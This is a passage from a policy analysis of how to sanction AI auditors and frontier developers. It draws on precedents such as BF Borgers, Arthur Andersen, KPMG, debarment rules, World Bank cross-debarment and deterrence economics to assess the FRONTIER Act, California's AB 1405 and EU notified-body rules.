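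**Decision.** Investigators tend to believe in their own cases, so somebody else should decide the penalty. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary must write procedures for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. Because the field is so small, most of the experts will have worked for the auditor, its competitors or its clients, so the panels will need conflict-of-interest rules too. AB 1405 does not specify whether California's agency may remove an accountant after the Board of Accountancy has investigated. The agency probably can, because the law's general ground for removal covers every registered auditor.

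**Publication.** AB 1405 requires the agency to publish details of registered auditors but not of removals. A developer that looked up a removed auditor on the agency's website could not tell whether the firm had been expelled, had retired or had never registered. The agency should publish each removal with its date and reasons. Publicizing an emergency suspension might ruin an auditor who is later found innocent, so the agency could tell the auditor's clients at once, in confidence, and wait for the decision before telling everyone else.

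**Appeal.** An auditor should not gain two years of business by bringing an appeal that it then loses. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a PCAOB penalty does not take effect while the SEC reviews it, unless the SEC orders otherwise. The hearings are also normally secret, so clients may keep relying on an auditor that the board has already decided to expel. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, emergency orders against developers stay in force during a court case unless the judge pauses them. That is the better model for serious breaches by auditors, provided the court can act within days.

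**Readmission.** None of the three American laws specifies when a removed auditor may return. Without such a rule, an agency might readmit a dishonest firm after a month or permanently exclude a careless one. A drafter could set a minimum period for each class of breach and require the applicant to prove that it has corrected the cause. California's agency will have some evidence for such decisions, because AB 1405 requires it to keep misconduct reports for ten years after an auditor leaves the registry.

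#### When the home country will not act

In Europe, the national authority must first investigate "without delay", tell the notified body its objections and hear its reply. A national authority may be reluctant to ruin a local firm, especially one that employs many people or certifies the country's exports. The EU AI Act's *Article 37* therefore allows the European Commission to suspend, restrict or withdraw a designation itself if the member state does not act on its request. The Commission must first consult a committee of national representatives. The United States has no equivalent for state registers, so if California declined to remove a dishonest auditor, no federal official could do it.

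### BF Borgers and the clients left behind

On 3 May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the Colorado audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from practising before it. The SEC found that staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as records of new audits. They had also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million.

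The ban took effect the same day. Most of the clients were small companies whose first-quarter reports were due on 15 May, so they had 12 days, or 17 with the usual extension, to find a new auditor and have it review their accounts. If ten other audit firms had shared all 369 clients equally, each would have needed to take on about two new clients a day for those 17 days. Any annual report filed after the ban also needed a new audit of every year it covered, so clients had to pay twice for the same years. Trump Media, the company behind Truth Social, hired a replacement within days, but some smaller companies missed the deadline and received warnings that they could lose their stock exchange listings.

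The SEC could hardly have let BF Borgers sign more audits after those findings, but it could have given the firm's clients more time. In March 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was facing prosecution, the SEC let Andersen's clients file unaudited accounts on time if they could not get a finished audit, and replace them with audited ones within 60 days. Investors had to wait for reliable figures, but they knew which accounts had not been audited.

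AI developers could face a worse problem, because few organisations can audit a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer up to $1 million for each day without a licensed IVO, and it has no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence. A developer that needed 90 days to find another IVO could in theory owe $90 million through no fault of its own. The Attorney General would probably not seek that much, but a developer should not have to rely on that.

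#### Certificates already issued

Under EU rules, a notified body that loses its status, wholly or partly, has ten days to tell the companies it has certified. The national authority must make sure that the body's files are kept, assess the effect on its certificates, and report to the Commission and other member states within three months. It must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates that were "unduly issued".

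Other certificates stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms that the AI systems concerned pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for them. The new body has 12 months from the withdrawal to finish its assessment, and the authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time to cover the remaining time. After a suspension, certificates can remain valid if, for example, the authority confirms within a month that the systems pose no such risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problems.

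These rules give honest companies time and keep someone responsible for the systems. Their weak point is that the authority has to confirm that the systems pose no risk, when their main independent assessment came from a body that has just lost its status. An authority without its own technical staff would have to guess or rely on what the company told it. The rules also depend on another notified body having time to take over, which may not be true for specialised systems.

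The experience of BF Borgers's clients and the EU's rules suggest the following transition rules for AI auditors:

- The removed auditor may sign nothing new, but its staff must answer a successor's questions.
- The authority tells every client on the day of the decision, because a disgraced auditor has a reason to delay.
- Each client gets 90 days to hire a replacement without penalty, unless it took part in the misconduct. The federal bill gives a developer the same 90 days when it first becomes large enough to need an IVO.
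- The authority takes a secure copy of the auditor's files. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to keep records for five years, but it defines an IVO as a licensed organisation, so a former IVO might argue that the duty had ended.
- Another auditor rechecks the old reports, starting with the most dangerous models.

The last rule need not be very expensive. An IVO must report on each client at least every six months, so one with four clients would write at least 16 reports in two years. The four most recent matter most, because they describe the models in use now. The Under Secretary could use a separate power in the bill to order extra assessments that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

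Cancelling an IVO's licence would not help people already injured by a model it had audited badly. The bill's immunity covers any IVO that held a licence "at the time of the assessment", so an IVO that obtained its licence with a false application would keep most of its protection from lawsuits even after losing the licence. Congress should deny this immunity to IVOs that obtained their licences by fraud.

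### Debarment from US government contracts

When a government debars a firm, it stops buying from that firm, which can still sell to everyone else. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most purchases by US agencies, officials may debar a firm to protect the government but not to punish the firm. They must decide whether the firm is "presently responsible", which roughly means that the government can trust it now. A firm that committed fraud may therefore escape debarment if it has since dismissed the culprits and repaired its controls, while a firm that did something less serious may be debarred if it denies everything.

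Officials can debar a firm after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity. They can also debar a firm without one if the evidence shows that it more likely than not seriously breached a government contract, or did something else serious enough to cast doubt on its responsibility. The firm has 30 days to respond to a notice of proposed debarment, but it normally cannot win new contracts while the decision is pending. If officials need to act during an investigation, they can suspend a firm on less evidence, usually for up to a year.

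Debarment should generally last no more than three years. The government lists the firm on SAM.gov, the website where its contractors register. The exclusion applies across the executive branch and to most federal grants. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason.

Many cases end in an administrative agreement, under which the firm stays eligible in return for reforms and outside monitoring. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts after the oil company agreed to plead guilty to crimes over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP accepted a five-year agreement on ethics, safety and corporate governance, with an independent auditor checking its compliance. Such agreements let the government demand reforms that exclusion alone would not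 produce, but their effectiveness depends on the quality of the monitoring.

#### An auditor and a developer

Suppose an evaluator invents test results for a private developer, and also earns $2 million of its $5 million annual revenue from testing models for federal agencies. The government could debar it even though the fraud involved no public money, because an agency has good reason to doubt the evaluator's other results. Three years of exclusion would cost it $6 million in revenue. Debarment would be especially useful against an auditor that has only done work under Illinois's SB 315, since Illinois has no auditor licence to cancel. It would have no effect on an auditor that never works for governments.

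A developer that hid a serious incident from California could also face debarment. A civil fine under SB 53 is not a listed cause for debarment, so officials would probably have to rely on the general cause. They might reasonably argue that an agency cannot trust a supplier that conceals its failures. If the developer then dismissed the executives responsible and disclosed its other incidents, the case would probably end in an administrative agreement.

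Debarring the developer might not keep its models out of government, because agencies often buy AI through a cloud company or another contractor. The regulation restricts subcontracts with debarred firms but makes an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, which could well include a standard AI model. To keep the model out, a drafter would have to name it in the exclusion.

### The World Bank's sanctions

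The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, has a wider choice of sanctions for firms that commit fraud or corruption in projects it finances. Suppose a government uses a Bank loan to hire a firm to test an AI system that decides who receives welfare payments. The table shows how each of the Bank's five sanctions might apply to the firm.

| Sanction | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
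| Letter of reprimand | Formal criticism, with no exclusion | The firm was slow to notice that one employee had exaggerated her qualifications |
| Conditional non-debarment | The firm stays eligible if it meets set conditions in time | The parent company knew nothing of the fraud but supervised its subsidiary badly |
| Debarment | Exclusion for a fixed period | The firm has already dismissed the culprits and has sound controls |
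| Debarment with conditional release | Exclusion for a minimum period, which ends only when the firm meets set conditions | The firm invented its test results and its managers knew |
| Restitution | Repayment or another financial remedy | The firm returns its fee to the government that hired it |

The usual starting point is debarment with conditional release after three years. To return, a firm typically has to show that it has a working compliance programme. This is better than a fixed term, which ends whether or not the firm has changed. But it is harder on small firms, which may not be able to afford the programme and could remain excluded permanently. An AI authority that adopted this approach should scale the conditions to the auditor's size.

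One official decides the case first, and a firm that disagrees can appeal to a separate Sanctions Board, which looks at the evidence afresh. The Bank can suspend the firm in the meantime. The Bank needs to show only that misconduct was more likely than not, but the misconduct has to be connected with the Bank's own work. A false audit of a model in California would fall outside its power unless the Bank was involved in the project.

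#### Cross-debarment

In 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks, for Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, agreed to enforce one another's debarments. If one of them publicly debars a firm for more than a year, the others normally do the same without a new investigation, though any of them can decline for legal or institutional reasons. In 2013 the World Bank debarred the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin Inc. and more than 100 of its affiliates for up to ten years, and the company also became ineligible for projects that the other four banks financed.

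Nothing similar exists for AI auditors. An auditor that California removed for selling a client's secrets could start work for a developer in Illinois the next week. If authorities recognised each other's removals, removal would be a much heavier penalty, but one authority's mistake would also spread to all the others. The development banks limit that danger by sharing only public decisions and ignoring short debarments. AI authorities could also refuse to recognise a removal unless the auditor had a hearing and the first authority gave written reasons. If an appeal overturned the original decision, the other removals should end automatically.

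### Starting again under a new name

The owner of a banned company can escape the ban by setting up another company. American bus and lorry regulators call such firms "chameleon carriers". In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. A few weeks earlier, regulators had ordered the operator's previous company off the road, and he had carried on under a new name.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later compared new carriers' details with those of older carriers that had a reason to hide their past. It found 1,136 suspicious matches among 2010 applicants, up from 759 in 2005. About 18% of the suspicious carriers from those years had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. A match does not prove that a carrier is hiding its past, since two honest firms can share an address, but the difference in crash rates suggests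 that many of the matched carriers were.

AB 1405 would make this kind of evasion easy. Applicants must give their business name and contact details, but they need not name their owners or disclose earlier removals. The law also has no express ground for refusing a registration. The owner of an auditor that California had removed could apply under another name the next day, with the same staff and operating procedure. The agency may be able to add questions about ownership and past removals by regulation, but the legislature should give it a clear power to refuse registrations.

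The Federal Acquisition Regulation treats firms as affiliates if one controls the other or the same people control both. Signs of control include family ties and shared managers, premises or employees. Another sign is a business set up after a firm is excluded, with similar owners, managers or key staff. Officials can extend a debarment to an affiliate if they name it and give it a chance to respond.

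Such a test works only if the authority knows who owns the applicant. The federal AI bill would require a privately held large developer to name everybody who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years, including owners of a predecessor company. The penalty for a false statement would be $10,000 for each day of non-compliance. The bill does not expressly require the same disclosure from IVOs, although the regulations must cover their funding. A drafter could apply the developers' ownership rule to auditors.

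An auditor might also resign before the authority can remove it. If the law covers only "registered" auditors, as AB 1405 does, the agency may have to drop its investigation, and the owner could return later with a clean record. The authority should have the power to finish the case and record that the auditor left during it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that loses its licence could also keep working as an IVO's subcontractor, because subcontractors do not need a licence and the bill does not forbid IVOs from hiring those that have lost one.

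These rules should exclude only a removed auditor's owners and managers, and anyone else at the firm who took part in the breach or knew about it and did nothing. AI auditing has too few experts to lose honest ones, and an employee who reported the breach should be free to start a competing firm.

A debarred developer would find it harder to start again, because it would need data centres and hundreds of staff. But it could sell or license its model to an unconnected company, which could offer it to the government. An affiliate test would not cover that company if the developer did not control it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders address this problem by binding the developer's successors. Unless an order provides otherwise, they also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A debarment rule for AI could use the same wording to prevent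 another company from offering the banned model to the government.

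## Deterring firms that are few and can move

Lawmakers hope that punishing one firm will discourage others. The usual test of whether a penalty does so comes from the economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. In his account, a government chooses how severely to punish and, by deciding how much to spend on police and courts, how many offenders it catches. A calculating firm compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with what it expects to lose, so a penalty deters it when:

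chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Doubling the fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the chance of detection. Larger fines cost the government almost nothing, but inspectors must be paid, so lawmakers tend to set large fines and fund few inspectors. This works badly against very rich firms, which may gain more from breaking the rules than the largest fine the law allows, and against poor firms, which can't pay.

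### A very large developer

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $65 billion, and reporting an incident would delay its next model by a few weeks and cost it $200 million in profit. These figures are hypothetical. The table compares three maximum fines like those in the AI laws.

| Maximum fine | Total | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of detection above which hiding the incident stops paying |
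|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | $1 million | 8 minutes | None; hiding pays even if detection is certain |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 2 days | 55% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days | 10% |

The daily fine grows with the time the developer stays silent, but after 30 days it would total only about four hours' revenue. Only the turnover fine would deter this developer at a low chance of detection, and only if the authority imposed the maximum. If the authority usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, or $195 million, the developer would profit from hiding the incident even if detection were certain.

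The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has one penalty on the scale of the turnover fine. Breaking an emergency order against a dangerous model would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year. Such orders are only for emergencies, so the penalty would not apply to an ordinary failure to report.

Becker's condition also treats the firm as one person, but an executive's incentives may differ from the firm's. An executive whose bonus depends on launching a model in March, and who plans to leave in June, may care little about a fine the company pays two years later. A personal penalty would matter more to them. Under the federal bill, individuals could face prison over emergency orders, but there is no personal penalty for hiding an incident.

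### A small auditor

Suppose a small auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's model, and the developer will switch auditors if the fault is reported. Keeping the client is worth $4 million to the auditor after costs. If the authority catches one false report in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make honest reporting the better choice. If it catches half of them, a fine of just over $8 million is enough.

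The auditor may not have $8 million. If its owners take out the profits every year, so that the firm never holds more than $1.5 million, a $40 million fine would deter it no more than a $1.5 million one, because either would take everything it has. The owners would still profit even if detection were certain. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties that cannot pay in full what they legally owe, and noted that they include firms as well as individuals.

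A rich company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns very little. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates to determine which duties apply. But the bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably include it anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or".

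#### Insurance and bonds

One remedy is to make auditors buy liability insurance, so that an insurer pays what the auditor can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when the insurer can observe their level of care, and less careful when it can't. An insurer that saw the results of repeat tests could charge a sloppy auditor more. Without those results, it would charge all auditors about the same, so they would have less to fear from their mistakes.

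Insurance is better suited to carelessness than to fraud, because insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. They may also not want to cover AI-related risks at all. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would also leave licensed auditors with few lawsuits to insure against.

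The law could instead require the auditor to deposit money before it starts work and forfeit it after a serious breach. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $8 million even at a 50% chance of detection. The auditor could buy a bond from a financial company for much less, perhaps $160,000 a year at a rate of 2%, but then the financial company's money would be at risk. The bond would deter the auditor only if the financial company checked the auditor's work or took security from the auditor's owners. Shavell warned that requirements like these can also shut out firms with few assets. In AI auditing, those would include many of the small specialist groups that know most about testing models.

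#### Individuals and future work

Fining the auditor's employees would not solve the problem, because most of them have less money than the firm. The economist Guillaume Pommey modelled how a regulator should divide a fine between someone who directs work and someone who carries it out. He found that the regulator should put the whole fine on the person in charge if the person who carries out the work might be unable to pay. This suggests fining the owners of an auditor that has no money. By the same reasoning, a developer that asked for a false pass should pay most of the fine, since it can afford to.

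A ban on working as an auditor punishes even people who have no savings, but it is less severe for AI specialists than for accountants, because an AI tester can often get a better-paid job at a developer, while an accountant who loses the right to audit may never earn as much again. A ban would deter testers more if it also covered safety testing jobs at developers, at least where the results go to the authority.

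For the firm, losing future work is usually the strongest threat. Suppose the auditor expects its other clients to bring in $3 million in profit a year for five years, or $15 million. Removal from the register would then deter it from filing the false report if the chance of detection were above about 27%. Achieving that chance of detection is much easier than collecting $8 million from a firm that has $1.5 million. The threat is weaker for an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer. It will lose that income if it tells the truth, so losing its registration for lying would cost it little more. Limiting how much an auditor may earn from one client therefore strengthens every penalty that takes away future work.

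### Too few to close

The threat of removal deters an auditor only if the auditor believes the authority would carry it out. In March 2002 US prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, with obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. Clients began to leave well before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, very few of whom had worked on Enron. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little of the firm remained.

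Three months after that ruling, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, which cost the government at least $2.5 billion in unpaid tax. Prosecutors charged the firm but agreed to drop the charge if it paid $456 million, gave up much of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A conviction would probably have closed KPMG and left three large firms. In a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey published in 2008, 82% of the largest American companies said they already had no more than three auditors to choose from.

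Critics think prosecutors drew too broad a lesson from Andersen's collapse. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. This finding is a good reason to doubt that prosecuting a manufacturer or a bank will destroy it. It is less reassuring about audit firms, because they need both a legal right to practise and the trust of people who cannot check their work.

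Prosecutors also tried to punish the people at KPMG who had sold the shelters. But a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former staff because the government had pressured KPMG, which feared an indictment, to stop paying their legal fees. Every large audit firm could see from the 2005 settlement how far the government would go to avoid closing one, though nobody can show that the settlement encouraged KPMG's staff to use stolen inspection lists a decade later.

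#### A market with three auditors

AI auditing could have fewer firms than accounting. Suppose the government has licensed three IVOs, each able to assess three developers, and eight developers need assessment. If it revokes one licence, the other two IVOs can assess only six developers, so two would have no auditor and could each owe up to $1 million a day. An official would probably look for a milder penalty to avoid this, and the auditor would expect that. With six IVOs of the same size, the official could revoke one licence and the other five could still assess all eight developers.

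The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report to congressional committees on this market every year. The reports would cover the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry. The reports would be useful, but the bill doesn't require anyone to act on them. Congress could require the Under Secretary for AI Security to act when spare capacity falls below, say, the capacity of the largest IVO. The government could then train its own testers as a reserve, or pay new auditors' start-up costs, before it had to remove an IVO.

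Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition would make the threat of revocation more credible, but it would also help developers find auditors who ask fewer questions. An authority that encourages new auditors therefore needs to check more of their work.

#### A handful of developers

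The bill would cover few developers too. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the most advanced end of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Probably fewer than ten companies in the world have enough revenue and AI spending to face its heaviest duties. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so that number might fall without a vote in Congress.

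Heavy penalties are hard to use on such companies for the same reason they were hard to use on KPMG. If hospitals, banks and the army all depend on one developer's model, an order to withdraw it could do more immediate harm than the breach. The bill partly deals with this by letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model for only some users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could, for example, stop a model from operating computers unsupervised while still letting doctors ask it questions. Developers have more reason to fear a narrow restriction like this than a total ban, because an authority is more likely to use it.

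### Threats to leave, and actual moves

A company can also avoid a rule without breaking it by moving its headquarters, keeping a product out of a market, or choosing a lenient auditor or state. AI companies have talked about moving their headquarters more often than they have moved them.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of state officials' scrutiny of its plan to become a more conventional company. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month, the state's Attorney General allowed the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California.

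No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. Moving to Texas would not help a developer much in avoiding the law, because a state can generally regulate any company that does business within its borders, wherever the company has its head office. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a foreign company with American customers.

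Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and dismissed most of its Chinese staff. American limits on investment in Chinese AI were probably one reason, and safety rules do not seem to have played a part. The move suggests that a young AI company can leave a country within months if it has strong enough reasons, though a developer that owns data centres would find it harder.

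Companies have kept products out of markets more often. In 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still did not allow people and companies based there to use those models. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025. Both cases show that large companies will give up sales in a rich market, at least for a while, but neither is evidence about incident reporting or audits, because Meta mainly blamed uncertainty about privacy law and Apple blamed competition law.

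The evidence that services will leave American states over regulation is still a prediction. In December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned that some might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports no example of a service that has done so. Schruers was mainly worried about costs for smaller businesses, and the frontier laws mostly do not apply to them.

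Companies and their allies have had more success by attacking the rules, and a developer that can get a law changed has little reason to pay for a move. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. A Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

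#### Shopping for a lenient regulator

There is no evidence yet on whether frontier developers will shop for lenient auditors, because the first compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. In a cautionary case from banking, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form in 2007, which moved it from its existing federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many people considered more lenient. That office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to welcome them. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

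Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues compared how the two groups rated the same banks, and reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, the difference cannot come from federal examiners getting worse banks. States that compete to host AI auditors might be lenient in the same way, particularly if registration fees fund the register.

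### Making access to customers depend on compliance

A government can stop firms from escaping a rule by moving if it attaches the rule to their customers. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, is a clear test of this approach. For more than a decade, China had refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect Chinese firms that audited companies whose shares traded in New York.

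The act penalized the auditors' clients. If the board could not fully inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban US trading in that company's shares. Congress later cut the period to two years. More than 200 Chinese companies, together worth about $1 trillion, had shares listed in the United States.

In August 2022 Chinese regulators signed an agreement to open the files. The board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's firm in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. Seven of the eight audits its staff reviewed had serious deficiencies. The board could now also punish Chinese auditors, and in 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million because their staff had cheated on training tests.

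This is a single case, and China may have had other reasons to agree, such as a weak economy that needed foreign investment. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They may well have held the files that China least wanted foreigners to see, so the board perhaps never gained access to the most sensitive ones. Even so, China had resisted years of negotiation, and it gave way less than two years after Congress set a deadline.

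The threat worked because the ban was automatic, the clients had a lot to lose and no other stock market could easily replace New York. An AI law could copy it by allowing a developer to sell to American customers only if it had given a recognised auditor full access. A country with a smaller market can still have some influence. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy information and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later.

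The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a rule. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the United States without filing a statement about its owners and offices and paying a fee. But the specific fine for violating this requirement is only $10,000 a day, which the developer in the example would earn in about five seconds. The stronger deterrent would be an injunction, which the Attorney General could ask a court to issue. The statement also does not cover audits. A drafter could require the developer to attach its latest audit report, so that a developer that refused an audit could not lawfully operate.

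Controlling developers' access to customers gives a government no leverage over a foreign developer that uses a dangerous model only internally. It also fails against open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because a ban on sales does not remove the copies people already have. And if the best models come from only a few companies, the customers who lose access may suffer more than the developer.

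### Recognising other governments' sanctions

Governments can also make moving less attractive by recognising one another's penalties, as the development banks do with debarment. Recognising only approvals makes moving more attractive, because a firm can then get approval from the most lenient authority and use it everywhere.

The EU has had this problem with medical devices, because a notified body approved by one country can certify products for the whole Union. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a Chinese company with a hip implant that had known dangers, and found a notified body in the Czech Republic willing to approve it. American states could avoid this by accepting another state's registered auditors only if that state shared its disciplinary records and barred auditors whom other states had removed.

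#### Federal preemption

A national law that overrides state rules prevents firms from shopping between states for weaker rules, but a weak national regulator would then weaken the rules everywhere. The *Frequently Asked Questions* that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote about the June 2026 draft responds to this worry by noting that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

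The July bill limits that protection. Once the US Attorney General sues a developer, no state may sue over the same violations, and any existing state case must wait. The state case resumes only if the federal one is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. If a friendly administration settled for a small sum, the developer would argue that the states' claims had ended too. Congress could prevent this by letting a state object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

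The rewritten bill that Broadband Breakfast describes would let stricter state laws stand. This suits the problem of mobile firms well, because no state could attract developers with weaker rules than the federal ones. But the industry would lose the uniformity it wants, and courts would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose a state doubled the fine for hiding an incident but barred officials from using a developer's report against the developer. The developer could argue that the second rule made the law less protective, even if that rule led to more reports.

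States may have to deal with mobile firms by themselves for some time. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill had failed, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

### Would bad publicity work better?

Some people argue that a few famous companies fear publicity more than fines. The best evidence for this comes from studies of accounting fraud. In a 2008 paper, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They estimated that these companies lost more than seven times as much share value through damaged reputations as through all legal penalties. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo later found that British financial regulators' announcements of misconduct caused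 reputational losses almost nine times as large as the fines.

But the British companies suffered these losses in share value only when they had wronged their customers or investors, not outsiders. Karpoff had found something similar for pollution in a 2005 study with John Lott and Eric Wehrly. Polluting companies lost about as much share value as they paid in legal costs, so little or none of the loss came from damage to their reputations. A company that pollutes a river may still be a reliable supplier, so its customers have less reason to leave than if it had cheated them.

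Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who do no business with the developer. Fear of bad publicity should therefore do more to stop a developer from leaking customers' data than to stop it from underestimating the chance that a stranger will use its model to build a weapon. Customers angry about a safety failure may also be unable to switch if only two or three companies sell models good enough for their work. These studies measure share prices, so they are a weaker guide to developers that are not publicly traded.

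Public attention to AI is unusually strong, though, and it can hurt a company through politics as well as through its share price. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and describes incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies. Journalists and legislators can watch eight developers much more closely than they could watch 8,000 factories. A scandal could lead to a law that costs a developer far more than any existing fine. Because that law would also burden innocent competitors, each developer has a stronger interest in its rivals' behaviour than in its own.

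Publicity also deters developers only if incidents come to light, and a developer that fears publicity has an extra reason to hide an incident. An authority can counter this by naming every developer it penalises for concealment, so that the worst publicity would go to those that hid incidents.

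## Choosing between sanctions and supervision

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he proves that claim, any penalty will come after 80 failures. A legislature can create a fine in one sentence and at almost no cost, but officials can impose it only after proving a breach.

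Supervision means watching a firm continually and correcting problems before they cause harm. It needs expensive expert staff. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) put the pay of leading AI researchers at close to $1 million a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. At $1 million each, that budget would hire 100 people and leave nothing for computing power. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes neither the funding nor the permission to pay more. Its only fees cover the cost of handling large developers' disclosure statements.

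Supervisors can also adopt the firm's point of view, which economists call capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns teams of examiners to individual large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee had noticed this within three weeks of starting work.

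### Persuasion first, then escalation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-known way of combining the two approaches in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts by persuading a firm to comply, escalates if the firm does not cooperate, and relents when it does. They drew the penalties as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Punishing a well-meaning firm at once wastes money and causes resentment. Persuasion also works on a less well-meaning firm, provided it knows that tougher measures will follow if it does not cooperate.

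Suppose an AI auditor keeps incomplete records. The regulator might take these steps, stopping as soon as the auditor complied:

1. An inspector explains what is missing and agrees a date for putting it right.
2. The regulator sends a formal warning.
3. It fines the auditor.
4. It bans the auditor from taking new clients.
5. It suspends the auditor's licence, and finally cancels it.

An auditor caught selling a client's secrets should not get the first few steps.

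The evidence for escalation is fairly good. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives much higher fines to factories that repeatedly break air pollution rules. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated in 2020 that damage from pollution would rise by 164% if the agency fined every offender the same amount. That figure comes from an economic model of how factories would react, so it is less certain than an experimental result.

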